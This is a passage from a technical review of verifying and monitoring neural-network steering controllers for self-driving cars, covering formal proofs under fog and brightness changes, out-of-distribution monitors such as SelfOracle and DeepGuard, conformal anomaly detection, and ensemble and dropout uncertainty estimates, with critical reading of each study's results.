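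One of the two steering networks tested was based on NVIDIA's design, and the other was a larger ResNet18. For both, the verifier proved all five properties on ordinary images in less than a second each. Two properties required only that the network steer left on left-turn images and right on right-turn images. The other three required the steering to stay within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. When the set also included images with brightness changes of up to 20%, the NVIDIA-type network failed the 0.1 to 0.4 property. It also failed that property with moderate motion blur, but passed it with slight blur. The ResNet18 passed every blur test and failed two properties only when brightness varied by up to 50%.

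These proofs cover only images that the decoder can generate. To extend them to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the steering network gives nearly the same output for an image and its reconstruction, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. They can check this assumption on recorded images, but not on roads the decoder hasn't learned to generate. If the reconstruction omits a small pedestrian, the proof does not cover the original image.

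The choice of regions also weakens the result. The formal definition selects images for which the steering network's output is already in the required range. The proof then shows that the network behaves consistently between those images, but not that the range was right for them. Even with correct labels, a barely perceptible turn in a hairpin bend would satisfy the left-turn property.

### Steering between tested conditions

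Ghalan and colleagues dispense with a trained generator and blend pairs of simulated images. In CARLA they rendered a clear frame and a foggy frame from exactly the same camera position, and did the same for night and low sun. The blended image is

x(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear)

where s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). As with brightness, only one number is unknown. They divided its range into 16 pieces and used CROWN, a bound-propagation method, to bound the steering on each piece.

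The researchers used a highway and an arterial road. For each, they trained one network on clear images only and another on all four conditions. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs but only five layers. At each position, they calculated how far the blended image could move the steering from its value on the clear frame. The property required the average deviation along the whole road to stay within the 0.84-degree limit for any choice of s at each position. They then drove the same network under the same condition in the simulator for comparison.

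| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Highway, all four | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Arterial, all four | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

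The proof and the drive agree in ten of twelve cases. The highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers fitted the 1.85 seconds to drives on that road. However, the verdicts there stay the same over a fairly wide range of values. The researchers used the same value for the arterial road. In the one arterial case with a proof, the simulated car used up its entire margin.

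In the two cases of disagreement, the researchers found specific combinations of fog or darkness that pushed the average about 20% over the limit. The fog or darkness had to change in strength from one position to the next, always in the most harmful direction. This happened in none of the simulated drives. Real fog is patchy, but it would rarely vary so unfavourably.

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering deviated more at some intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. Full fog moved the average steering by 69% of the limit and full low sun by 37%, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both. But the deviation reached 101% of the limit at 41% fog and 187% at 60% low sun.

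Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. This explanation is doubtful, because the laps used the full-strength conditions, for which the calculated average was within the limit. More likely, errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. If the network steers too far left on one bend and too far right by the same amount on another, its average deviation is zero, but the car may leave the lane twice. Once the car has drifted, it also receives images that the calculation did not include. The researchers leave driving tests at the intermediate strengths to later work, so nobody yet knows whether those strengths are more dangerous than full-strength fog.

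On the arterial road, the calculation covered 133 positions about 14 metres apart and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Testing every combination of just ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ drives. But the proof doesn't cover the images between positions, and a blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like thin fog. The researchers had already abandoned a formula that imitated the simulator's fog fairly well, because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with random variation that two images cannot represent.

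### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of network size because it does not analyse the network's layers. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and uses the median output as the steering command. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) uses this median for regression.

The median cannot move far when the image changes slightly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let d be the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If d equals σ, the median for the changed image must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs for the original. If those percentiles are −0.5 and 0.7 degrees, the steering angle must stay within that range. Because the percentiles are estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only at a chosen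 level of confidence.

The permitted changes are small for images. A colour image of 66 by 200 pixels contains 39,600 values, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives d ≈ 0.78 when the values are scaled from 0 to 1. Even with very strong noise of σ = 0.5, the guaranteed range for such a change runs from about the 6th to the 94th percentile. Using 1,000 noisy copies of each frame at 30 frames per second would require running the network 30,000 times a second. The noise may also make the driving worse.

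In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) obtained tighter limits by also using the gradient of the smoothed output, which is how quickly that output changes with the image. They tested this on estimating how far a handwritten digit had been rotated, so the benefit for steering is still unknown.

### Adding the car's motion

A proof that the car stays in its lane also needs a model of the vehicle and a way to predict the image at each new position. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and Corso (2021) trained a network to generate the camera image for any position and heading of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, then joined it to the network that controls the aircraft.

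The verifier starts with a range of positions and headings and bounds the steering over that range. A model of the aircraft's motion then gives every position the aircraft could reach by the next step, and the process repeats. With this method, Katz and Corso proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

The verifier's overestimate of the vehicle's possible positions builds up from step to step. Suppose a vehicle is up to one metre off centre on either side, and at each step the controller halves its offset. After one step it is at most 0.5 metres off. But if the verifier treats position and correction as independent, it adds a position between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5, so the vehicle appears to drift outwards. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*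 (2024) reduces this overestimate by combining the network and the motion model into one calculation and analysing two steps together. It tests this on the same taxiing aircraft, with a controller that acts once per second.

That controller is simpler to analyse than DAVE-2 because its network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into steering. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* uses this separation to design a controller that tolerates a known error in the estimate, which extends its limits from the network to the whole system. DAVE-2 outputs the steering directly, so no later stage can compensate for an error. A closed-loop proof for a road car would also need a generator that draws other vehicles, junctions and changing light correctly, since the guarantee applies only to images the generator can produce.

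### How much of the road a proof covers

Bukhari and colleagues object that verification usually covers only inputs close to the images in the available data, so it gives no real guarantee for unseen data. Cheng also accepts that even a perfectly trained network would have no proof for conditions far from its training images. Ghalan and colleagues reply that testing is limited too, because tests are always finite, while one calculation covers every strength of fog between two images.

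Both points are correct, but an infinite number of cases is a poor measure of coverage, since there are infinitely many fog strengths even between 41% and 42%. It matters more whether the set includes the images the car will receive. Ten sets of two-step pixel changes, each around one frame, cover almost none of a drive. Such a set probably doesn't include even the next frame, because by then a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour has moved 67 centimetres and the lane markings have shifted in the image.

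The reply is stronger for a change that engineers can describe and that really occurs, such as a range of exposure settings or a camera misaligned by up to one degree. Testing only the two ends of such a range can miss a worse case in the middle, whereas a proof covers the whole range. The proof is still limited to what is in the underlying images, so if neither the clear nor the foggy frame contains a cyclist, it won't cover a scene with one.

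A counterexample, by contrast, is useful even if the original set of images covered little of the road. When a verifier finds that a plausible change in brightness moves the steering by more than 30 degrees, engineers can run the network on the altered image, confirm the failure and add similar images to the training data.

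## Monitors that compare the camera image with the training data

Tests and proofs cover only the images that engineers thought to include, and a car will eventually encounter others. A runtime monitor can check for them during the drive. The simplest kind uses only the camera image and measures how much it differs from the driving network's training images. Researchers call an image that differs too much out-of-distribution, and conditions like those in the training data nominal. A network trained in sunshine may steer badly in a snowstorm, so the monitor raises an alarm when it detects snow.

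Such a monitor is easy to add to an existing car because it needs no access to the driving network. But it only measures how unfamiliar an image is, and only experiments can show how often unfamiliar images coincide with the failures an assessor needs to know about.

### How SelfOracle scores an image

SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco, Calzana and colleagues built, uses an autoencoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder has to learn what its training images have in common. The researchers trained it on images from nominal laps, so it should rebuild images of a sunny road fairly accurately and images of a dark or rainy one badly.

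The reconstruction error e measures the difference. If an image has W × H pixels with C colour values each, x is the original and x′ is the rebuilt version, then

e = (sum of (x − x′)² over all pixels and colours) / (W × H × C)

One odd frame hardly affects the driving, so SelfOracle averages the error over the last k frames. Suppose k is 10, the error is usually 0.038 and the alarm threshold is 0.056, which the next calculation shows is realistic. A single frame with an error of 0.12 raises the average to only 0.046. If the error instead jumps to 0.08 and stays there, the average passes the threshold after five frames, or about half a second in the Udacity simulator.

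### Setting the threshold without any failures

Engineers cannot collect examples of conditions they have not foreseen, so SelfOracle's threshold is based only on reconstruction errors from nominal driving. The researchers fitted these errors with a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities and has a longer tail on the right. This distribution is suitable because each reconstruction error is a sum of squared pixel errors, and such a sum approximately follows a gamma distribution if the pixel errors are roughly normal.

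A gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape and a rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. For a variational autoencoder, which encodes each number in the list as a probability distribution instead of a single value, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392:

mean error = 15 / 392 ≈ 0.038

The standard deviation is √15 / 392, or about 0.010. Engineers then choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold at the error that nominal images exceed at that rate. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% rate and about 0.065 for a 1% rate.

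This calculation applies to single frames, but the alarm depends on an average over several. If the errors of ten successive frames were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.003 and would almost never reach 0.056 in nominal driving. Successive frames are very similar, however, so averaging narrows the spread much less. The accepted rate is therefore a design target, and engineers still have to measure the actual rate.

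### SelfOracle in darkness, rain, fog and snow

The researchers trained DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur until each could drive several laps of three Udacity tracks without failing. They then ran 72 two-lap simulations, testing every network on every track in eight conditions: nominal driving, a day-and-night cycle, rain, fog, snow, and that cycle combined with each type of weather. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds. A failure meant colliding or leaving the road.

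To score the monitors, the researchers divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames (about three seconds). An alarm counted as correct if it came in the window that ended 50 frames (more than four seconds) before a failure. Recall is the share of failures that a monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The false alarm rate is the share of safe windows that set off an alarm. The table combines the results for the three networks.

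| Monitor | Accepted rate | Recall | False alarms, altered tracks | False alarms, nominal | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 12% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 5% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 11% | 5.2% | 30% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 5% | 0.2% | 34% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 19% |
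| Frame predictor (LSTM) | 5% | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 32% |
| DeepRoad check | 5% | 33% | 10% | 5.4% | 12% |
| DeepRoad check | 1% | 21% | 6% | 4.0% | 11% |

The paper's introduction gives the 77% recall with a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, but no row of its results has both. At the threshold where it predicted 77% of failures, the monitor raised false alarms in 4.6% of nominal windows, roughly one a minute. At the stricter threshold, it raised nearly no false alarms but missed 44% of the failures.

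Precision was low at both thresholds. At the looser one, the variational autoencoder raised 1,432 alarms on the altered tracks, and only 405 correctly predicted a failure. Many of the other alarms probably came when the weather was unlike the training data but the car stayed on the road.

The type of autoencoder made a large difference. The convolutional one predicted only 4% of failures, probably because it rebuilt unfamiliar images nearly as well as familiar ones. The frame predictor, which estimates the current image from the preceding ones, separated dangerous windows from safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder across all thresholds. However, the gamma fit set the frame predictor's threshold so high that it predicted only 10% of failures. A team that compared monitors only by a score averaged over thresholds could therefore choose one that rarely raises an alarm.

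Performance declined only slightly when the alarm had to come about six seconds before the failure. The researchers warn that this may be a result of their test design, because the weather worsened gradually and was often bad long before the crash. A car that drives out of a tunnel into snow would get much less warning.

The reconstruction error also gives every pixel equal weight, which makes small hazards hard to detect. In an image of 66 by 200 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 200 pixels, or 1.5% of the image. Suppose the autoencoder leaves the pedestrian out, giving each of those pixels a squared error of 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The error for the whole image rises only from 0.038 to 0.042. An object with that error per pixel would have to fill about 8% of the image to reach the 5% threshold.

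### DeepRoad's input check and DeepGuard

The DeepRoad check in the table is older than SelfOracle. Zhang and colleagues passed each camera image through VGGNet, an existing network trained to classify everyday photographs, and used its internal values to describe the image's content and style. They reduced this description to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The check rejects an image if its average distance from the training images exceeds a preset threshold. In their experiments, most sunny images fell among the training images, while rainy and snowy images formed separate clusters.

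In the SelfOracle experiment, the same check predicted only a third of the failures. This comparison may be unfair to DeepRoad, because its code was not public and Stocco, Calzana and colleagues had to write their own version. They also had to limit it to a sample of 3,000 training images (the original used 600), because the method needs a lot of memory and computing time. But the two results are compatible, since distinguishing snow from sunshine is easier than identifying which snowy stretches will end in a crash.

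SelfOracle's alarms had no effect on the car, because the researchers evaluated them on recordings of the simulated drives. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used a similar monitor to control the car, with the same simulator, three driving networks and gamma method as SelfOracle. With a variational autoencoder and an accepted rate of 5%, the monitor predicted 84% of DAVE-2's failures and raised false alarms in 15% of safe windows. The figures were 80% and 13% for Epoch, and 94% and just under 10% for Chauffeur.

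Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, whose recall for DAVE-2 was 76%. However, they copied SelfOracle's figures from its paper instead of running it on their own recordings. The driving networks in the two studies were trained on different images and failed at different times, so the monitors may not explain the gap. Hussain and colleagues' other results also suggest that DeepGuard is sensitive to such differences. At an accepted false-alarm rate of 1%, DeepGuard raised almost no alarms, whereas SelfOracle still predicted 56% of failures.

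DeepGuard responds more strongly as the reconstruction error grows. From 0.05 it waits for the error to fall again and then warns the driver, from 0.059 it also slows the car, and from 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands over control. For DAVE-2 with the variational autoencoder, these measures prevented 88% of the predicted failures, or about 74% of all failures. The limits are based partly on the errors at which cars crashed in this simulator, so a different camera or autoencoder would need new ones.

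### Conformal anomaly detection

A gamma fit assumes that nominal errors follow a particular curve. Conformal anomaly detection avoids this assumption by comparing each new image directly with held-out nominal images. Cai and Koutsoukos applied it to driving in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

Engineers split the nominal images into a training set and a calibration set. They use the training set to build a strangeness score, such as a reconstruction error, and then score every calibration image. While the car drives, the monitor scores each new image and calculates its p-value, the share of calibration images that are at least as strange. If 30 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.015.

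If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order, the method guarantees that the chance of a p-value below a chosen limit is at most about that limit. With a limit of 1%, at most about one nominal image in a hundred sets off a false alarm. This holds for any strangeness score, even a random number, so the guarantee does not ensure that the monitor will detect snow.

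Video frames from a drive are not exchangeable, because each frame closely resembles the one before it. If a road sign makes one image look strange, the next few will look strange too. An alarm based on single p-values would also go off far too often, since even 1% of frames is one every five seconds at 20 frames per second. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combined N p-values, p₁ to p_N, into one number M. For any a between 0 and 1, let

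M(a) = (a × p₁^(a−1)) × … × (a × p_N^(a−1))

M is the average of M(a) over all values of a from 0 to 1. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in nominal driving, the expected value of M is 1, and the chance that M reaches 100 is at most 1%. Ten p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.2, while ten p-values of 0.01 give about 180 million. Because M grows so quickly, the monitor uses its logarithm.

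Cai and Koutsoukos tried two strangeness scores. The first comes from a variational autoencoder, which can rebuild the same image in many slightly different ways. The monitor generates, for example, ten versions of the current frame and calculates a p-value for each. They argue that these versions are exchangeable, so their p-values should be independent in nominal driving. This is doubtful because all the versions share whatever is unusual about the frame. In one nominal simulation, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly and the p-values fell until the car had passed it. To avoid alarms from such brief events, the monitor keeps a running total. At each frame it adds the logarithm of M, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets any negative total to zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

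The other score comes from a one-class network, which learns to map all nominal images close to a single point. An image's strangeness is its squared distance from that point, and M combines the p-values of the last N frames. With this score, the researchers accept that the p-values may not be independent. They assume that successive frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise, an assumption that is more plausible at a high frame rate and low speed.

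The researchers set the final alarm limit for both scores by trial and error, so the false alarm rates they report are experimental results and do not follow from the guarantee.

### Conformal monitors in CARLA

The main experiment used an emergency braking system in which a network with the same arrangement of layers as DAVE-2 estimated the distance to a stopped car, and a separate controller applied the brakes. Both the network and the monitors had trained on light rain, from 0 to 20 out of 100 on CARLA's scale. In 92 of 200 simulations, the rain increased beyond 20. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped car. The average error in testing was about half a metre.

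At their best settings, both monitors detected the heavier rain in all 92 simulations and raised no false alarms in the other 108. The one-class network took an average of 13 frames, or 0.66 seconds, to detect it after the rain passed 20. At the starting speeds of 90 to 100 km/h, a car travels about 17 or 18 metres in that time. The variational autoencoder with ten versions per frame took 0.93 seconds.

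These results are good, but each simulation was short. One that the researchers describe in detail lasted seven seconds. By the calculation used for failure-free road tests, 108 simulations without a false alarm support only a false-alarm rate below about 3% per simulation. The researchers also seem to have chosen the alarm limits using the same 200 simulations. The monitors' task was to detect rain above 20, whether or not it led to a collision.

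A second experiment used CARLA's own end-to-end driving network, which controls steering, acceleration and braking. Other researchers had found that two black lines painted on the road could make the car leave its path at a right turn. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 simulations, including the 36 in which the car did not crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone could show which lines would cause a crash. They had only 127 calibration images for this network and give no false alarm rate for it.

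The one-class network needed about 2 milliseconds per frame, less than the driving network. The variational autoencoder needed 37 milliseconds for ten versions of each frame and 75 for twenty. The braking system received an image every 50 milliseconds, so the autoencoder could not have kept up with twenty versions.

### Identifying what has changed

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates the cause. If rain has blinded the camera, for example, the car might switch to radar. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues built a monitor that can distinguish rain from brightness and ran it beside a DAVE-2 network in CARLA (*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021).

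Training a variational autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty that pulls the distribution of each encoded number towards a standard bell curve. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a factor β. If β is greater than 1, the autoencoder can store less information and tends to use different numbers for factors that vary independently. The researchers used a β of 1.4 and 30 encoded numbers. They compared scenes in which mainly the rain or mainly the brightness varied, and noted which numbers responded most. They chose one number to indicate rain, another to indicate brightness, and a group of five to detect any change.

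The monitor measures how far the distributions of the chosen numbers are from the bell curve. It converts these distances into p-values and combines them over 20 frames, as Cai and Koutsoukos do. When the rain increased beyond the training range, the general detector and the rain indicator rose, but the brightness indicator did not. When rain and brightness both changed, both indicators rose. On an unfamiliar road in familiar weather, only the general detector rose, which correctly suggested a cause other than rain or brightness.

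The detector's F1 score was 97% across a nominal scene, a scene with both changes and the scene on the unfamiliar road. On the unfamiliar road, the monitor scored only 46% for ruling out rain and brightness as the cause, though the rival monitors scored about 1%. Ramakrishna and colleagues call this measure precision but define it with the usual formula for recall. Swapping precision and recall does not change the F1 score.

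The monitor took 12.6 frames on average, almost a second, to raise an alarm. The test car, moving at half a metre per second, travelled about 50 centimetres in that time. At 72 km/h it would have travelled 19 metres. Using only five of the 30 numbers also made the monitor fast enough for the test. It needed 74 milliseconds per frame on one processor core, just under the 77 available, compared with about 400 milliseconds when using all 30.

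The researchers also ran a small trial on real photographs from nuImages, a collection related to nuScenes. They trained the monitor on scenes with both traffic and pedestrians, then tested it on a scene that never had both at once. It flagged 65 of 70 images as unfamiliar. But most of these were unfamiliar because they showed hardly any pedestrians, which usually makes a road easier to drive, so braking the car in response would add a risk without removing one.

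### Features from larger image networks

Newer monitors can use vision foundation models, which are large networks already trained on very varied images, instead of learning about images from a few thousand frames of driving. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to convert each image into several hundred numbers or more, then fits a probability distribution to the numbers for the Cityscapes driving images. The monitor treats a new image as unfamiliar if this distribution gives it a low probability density. This resembles DeepRoad's check, but it describes the image much better and uses a full distribution in place of an average distance.

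The comparison set each monitor's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The best combination used the image encoder from the Grounding DINO model. It wrongly accepted between 2% and 8% of images taken in real fog, at night or in snow, but 35% of those taken in real rain. It detected all the images with artificial raindrops on the lens, so it may have relied on the drops to detect rain, and the photographs of real rain had none. It also missed 16% of images with unexpected objects on the road, such as lost cargo. SelfOracle's pixel error would probably do worse on small objects.

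The method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of foundation model. With one version of another model, DINOv2, it missed 67% of the images in real rain and 38% of those in snow. Keser and colleagues compared many combinations on these datasets, so their best result is probably somewhat optimistic for conditions they did not test.

To find out whether unfamiliar images also cause errors, they tested networks that label each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The networks had been trained on Cityscapes, and the test images showed roads in India. One network's accuracy score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 43.6 out of 100 on all the Indian images, 46.9 on the more familiar half and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. Familiarity therefore predicts accuracy, but only weakly, since rejecting three quarters of the images would raise the score by less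 than six points. None of these tests involved steering, so they do not show how many driving failures such a monitor would predict.

### Faults that the image cannot reveal

All these monitors give an image the same score whichever network is driving. In the SelfOracle experiments, Chauffeur failed less often than DAVE-2 on the altered tracks: 121 windows preceded a failure for Chauffeur, compared with 196 for DAVE-2. SelfOracle reacted to bad weather in the same way for both networks, so a larger share of its alarms for Chauffeur were unnecessary. At the looser threshold, its precision was 33% for DAVE-2 and 20% for Chauffeur.

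A more serious consequence is that the monitor misses faults inside the driving network. Suppose a faulty update corrupts some of the network's weights, or mislabelled data train it to steer left at a certain type of junction. On a sunny day the images are familiar and the reconstruction error is low, so the monitor raises no alarm as the car leaves the road. An ensemble, which compares the outputs of several driving networks, could detect some of these faults. SelfOracle's experiment could not expose this weakness because it used only networks that had already driven nominal laps without failing.

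The predictor that used VAD's planned path showed that the driving network's output can contain a lot of information about coming errors. Advani and colleagues obtained a similar result for LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. Given one frame with a large map error and one without, a monitor that used only LaneSegNet's output identified the frame with the large error 82.5% of the time. Unlike SelfOracle, these monitors need examples of errors for training, which engineers may not have for conditions they did not foresee.

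## Monitors that read the network's own uncertainty and activity

A monitor that uses only camera images gives a sound driving network and a faulty one the same score. It needs information from the network itself to tell them apart, but DAVE-2 outputs only a single number, with no measure of uncertainty. Researchers therefore collect several outputs for the same image or examine the network's internal values while it drives.

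### Several answers instead of one

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training images in a different order. The members should output similar steering angles on familiar images, because they were trained to give the same answers on such images, but their outputs may differ on unfamiliar ones.

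Every member processes every camera image. If N members output the angles a₁ to a_N, their mean m can serve as the steering command, and the measure of doubt is the variance:

((a₁ − m)² + … + (a_N − m)²) / N

Suppose five members output 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees on a clear road. The mean is 2.0 and the variance 0.02. In fog, the same members output −1.0, 0.5, 2.0, 4.0 and 4.5 degrees. The mean is still 2.0, so the car would steer as before, but the variance is now 4.3.

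Monte Carlo dropout gets several steering angles for each image from one network. Engineers normally use dropout layers only in training, to stop the network from relying too much on any one unit, and disable them afterwards so that the same image always produces the same output. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave the layers on and run the network on each image, say, 32 times. Each run switches off different units and gives a slightly different angle. The monitor then calculates the mean and variance of the 32 angles.

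A dropout monitor needs only one set of weights, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that copies of one network with random units switched off vary as separately trained networks would. If a unit adds 2 degrees to the steering angle and dropout switches it off in 5% of runs, that unit alone contributes 2² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19 square degrees to the variance, however many similar images the network has trained on. The monitor may therefore report uncertainty on a familiar bend.

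### Missing knowledge, noise and shared mistakes

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of examples, as when a network trained only on images of sunny roads is used on a snow-covered one. More recordings reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the answers the network learns from, for example when drivers facing the same bend start to turn at different points, and more recordings of the same kind don't reduce it.

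The variance of an ensemble of plain steering networks measures mainly the missing knowledge. Consider again the stopped car that half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right. Training on squared error pushes every member towards steering straight ahead, so the members agree closely on the worst possible answer. To register the noise, each member would also have to estimate how widely the drivers' answers spread. The total variance is then

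average of the members' own variances + variance of their means

For the stopped car the first term would be large, and on the snowy road the second should be.

Members can also agree because they have all learned the same mistake. Suppose member i's error is b + dᵢ, where b is common to all members and dᵢ is its own. Then b cancels out of the variance. If the correct angle on the clear road above were −1 degree, all five members would be about 3 degrees wrong and the variance would still be 0.02. Adding 45 more members would not help, because b comes from flaws they share, such as mislabelled images or a shortcut in the data. Five copies of PilotNet trained in mid-2019 would probably all have steered by the distortions in the warped images.

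### From variance to an interval in degrees

An engineer cannot tell from a variance of 4.3 how far wrong the command might be. Conformal calibration, which Cai and Koutsoukos applied to image scores, can turn the variance into an interval around the steering angle. Engineers take, for example, 999 held-out images with recorded human steering. For each one they divide the size of the ensemble's error by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). They sort these ratios and call the 950th smallest q. If s is the standard deviation for a new image, the interval is

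m ± q × s

If q is 4, the interval is 2.0 ± 0.6 degrees on the clear road and 2.0 ± 8.3 degrees in the fog. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the interval contains the human driver's angle with probability at least 95%.

This gives an assessor a figure to compare with the space in the lane. It also corrects some overconfidence, because mistakes that the members share on the calibration images increase the ratios and therefore q. But the 95% is an average over all images, and the misses may cluster on sharp bends. The 95% also refers to the angle the human chose, which is not the only safe one. An assessor would most want the guarantee in snow, but it does not hold there if the calibration images were sunny.

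### Ensembles, dropout and their rivals on DAVE-2

Grewal and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of these methods on DAVE-2, using recordings from the Udacity simulator that contained 265 failures. Some came from 21 laps in extreme conditions such as snow at night, and others from 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest came from laps in sunshine, driven by networks that were deliberately made faulty by introducing realistic mistakes into their training.

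The researchers tried ensembles of 2 to 120 members, and dropout with 2 to 128 runs per image. A dropout rate of 5% worked best, and the network could not finish a lap at rates above 40%. They took the highest variance in each window of about a second and set the alarm threshold with the gamma fit from SelfOracle. An alarm had to come one, two or three seconds before the car left the track.

They ranked the monitors by the F3 score. If P is precision and R is recall, then

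F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

This score penalises a missed failure much more than a false alarm. A monitor that predicts every failure gets 91% even if half its alarms are false. The figures below are averages over the three warning times, and all except those in the last column are percentages.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3, extreme weather | F3, moderate weather | F3, faulty networks | F3, average | Time per image |
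|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79 | 96 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 | Under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | About 105 times an ensemble's |

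ThirdEye, an earlier monitor from some of the same researchers, computes scores from maps of the image regions that influence the steering. Using 64 or 128 dropout runs instead of 32 made the results slightly worse, with F3 scores of 73 and 74.

The averages don't show that SelfOracle beat the five-member and ten-member ensembles in extreme weather, where the images themselves look very strange. It was weaker on the faulty networks, where its average recall was 57%, and only 41% when predicting three seconds ahead.

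In moderate weather, all the monitors were weak at early warning. The 5-member and 50-member ensembles predicted all the failures one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead. The 10-member ensemble predicted 79% at three seconds, and the other monitors 62 or 63%. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 metres in one second and 40 metres in three. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds enough to avoid a failure at that speed, so the three-second figures are more useful for planning.

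The times come from a desktop processor running the ensemble members in parallel. DAVE-2 is small enough to run many copies at once, at about 4.7 megabytes each. All 50 members together used 1.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 27.6 for SelfOracle. A car's computer might not be able to run even four extra copies of a planner hundreds of times larger.

The scoring favours the monitors. The researchers report each one at the threshold that gave the best F3 score on these same failures, which an engineer could not have known beforehand. This matters less for the ensembles, which did well at every threshold. The account of false alarms is also inconsistent. According to the method section, they were counted on nominal laps, of which the evaluation had only three, but the results section describes the precision figures as measured in abnormal conditions. A precision of 100% therefore doesn't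 show how often the alarm would go off in a month of ordinary driving.

### Mirrored images and a conflicting result

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) had tested ensembles on largely the same recordings and got much worse results. They mainly studied MarMot, a monitor that needs less computation than an ensemble. While the car drives, MarMot makes an altered copy of each camera image, runs the network on both versions and checks that the two outputs match.

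If f(x) is the steering for the camera image x, and x′ is the mirrored copy, the score is

|−f(x) − f(x′)|

If the network steers 2 degrees left for the camera image and 0.5 degrees right for the mirrored one, the score is 1.5 degrees. The other checks darken the image, change its colours, add noise or blur it, and the steering angle should stay the same. MarMot adds up the last ten scores, giving recent ones more weight, and raises an alarm when the sum is more than 10% above the highest value from nominal driving.

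The mirror check assumes that the camera is in the middle of the car and that the task has no preferred side, so it can't be used for overtaking. It also assumes that when a network is wrong, its outputs for the original and mirrored images will be inconsistent. A network that mistakes a shadow for a lane edge may well make the mirrored mistake in the mirrored image, in which case the outputs match and the check misses the error.

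| Monitor on DAVE-2 | Weather failures caught | Faulty-network failures caught | False alarms, nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 54% | 43% | 20% |
| MarMot, changed colours | 17% | 88% | 20% |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 22% | 0% |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 17% | 46% | 20% |

The paper calls the second check "increase contrast", but the procedure it describes gives every pixel the same colour saturation. The nominal data allowed only ten chances for a false alarm, so the 20% false-alarm rate represents two false alarms.

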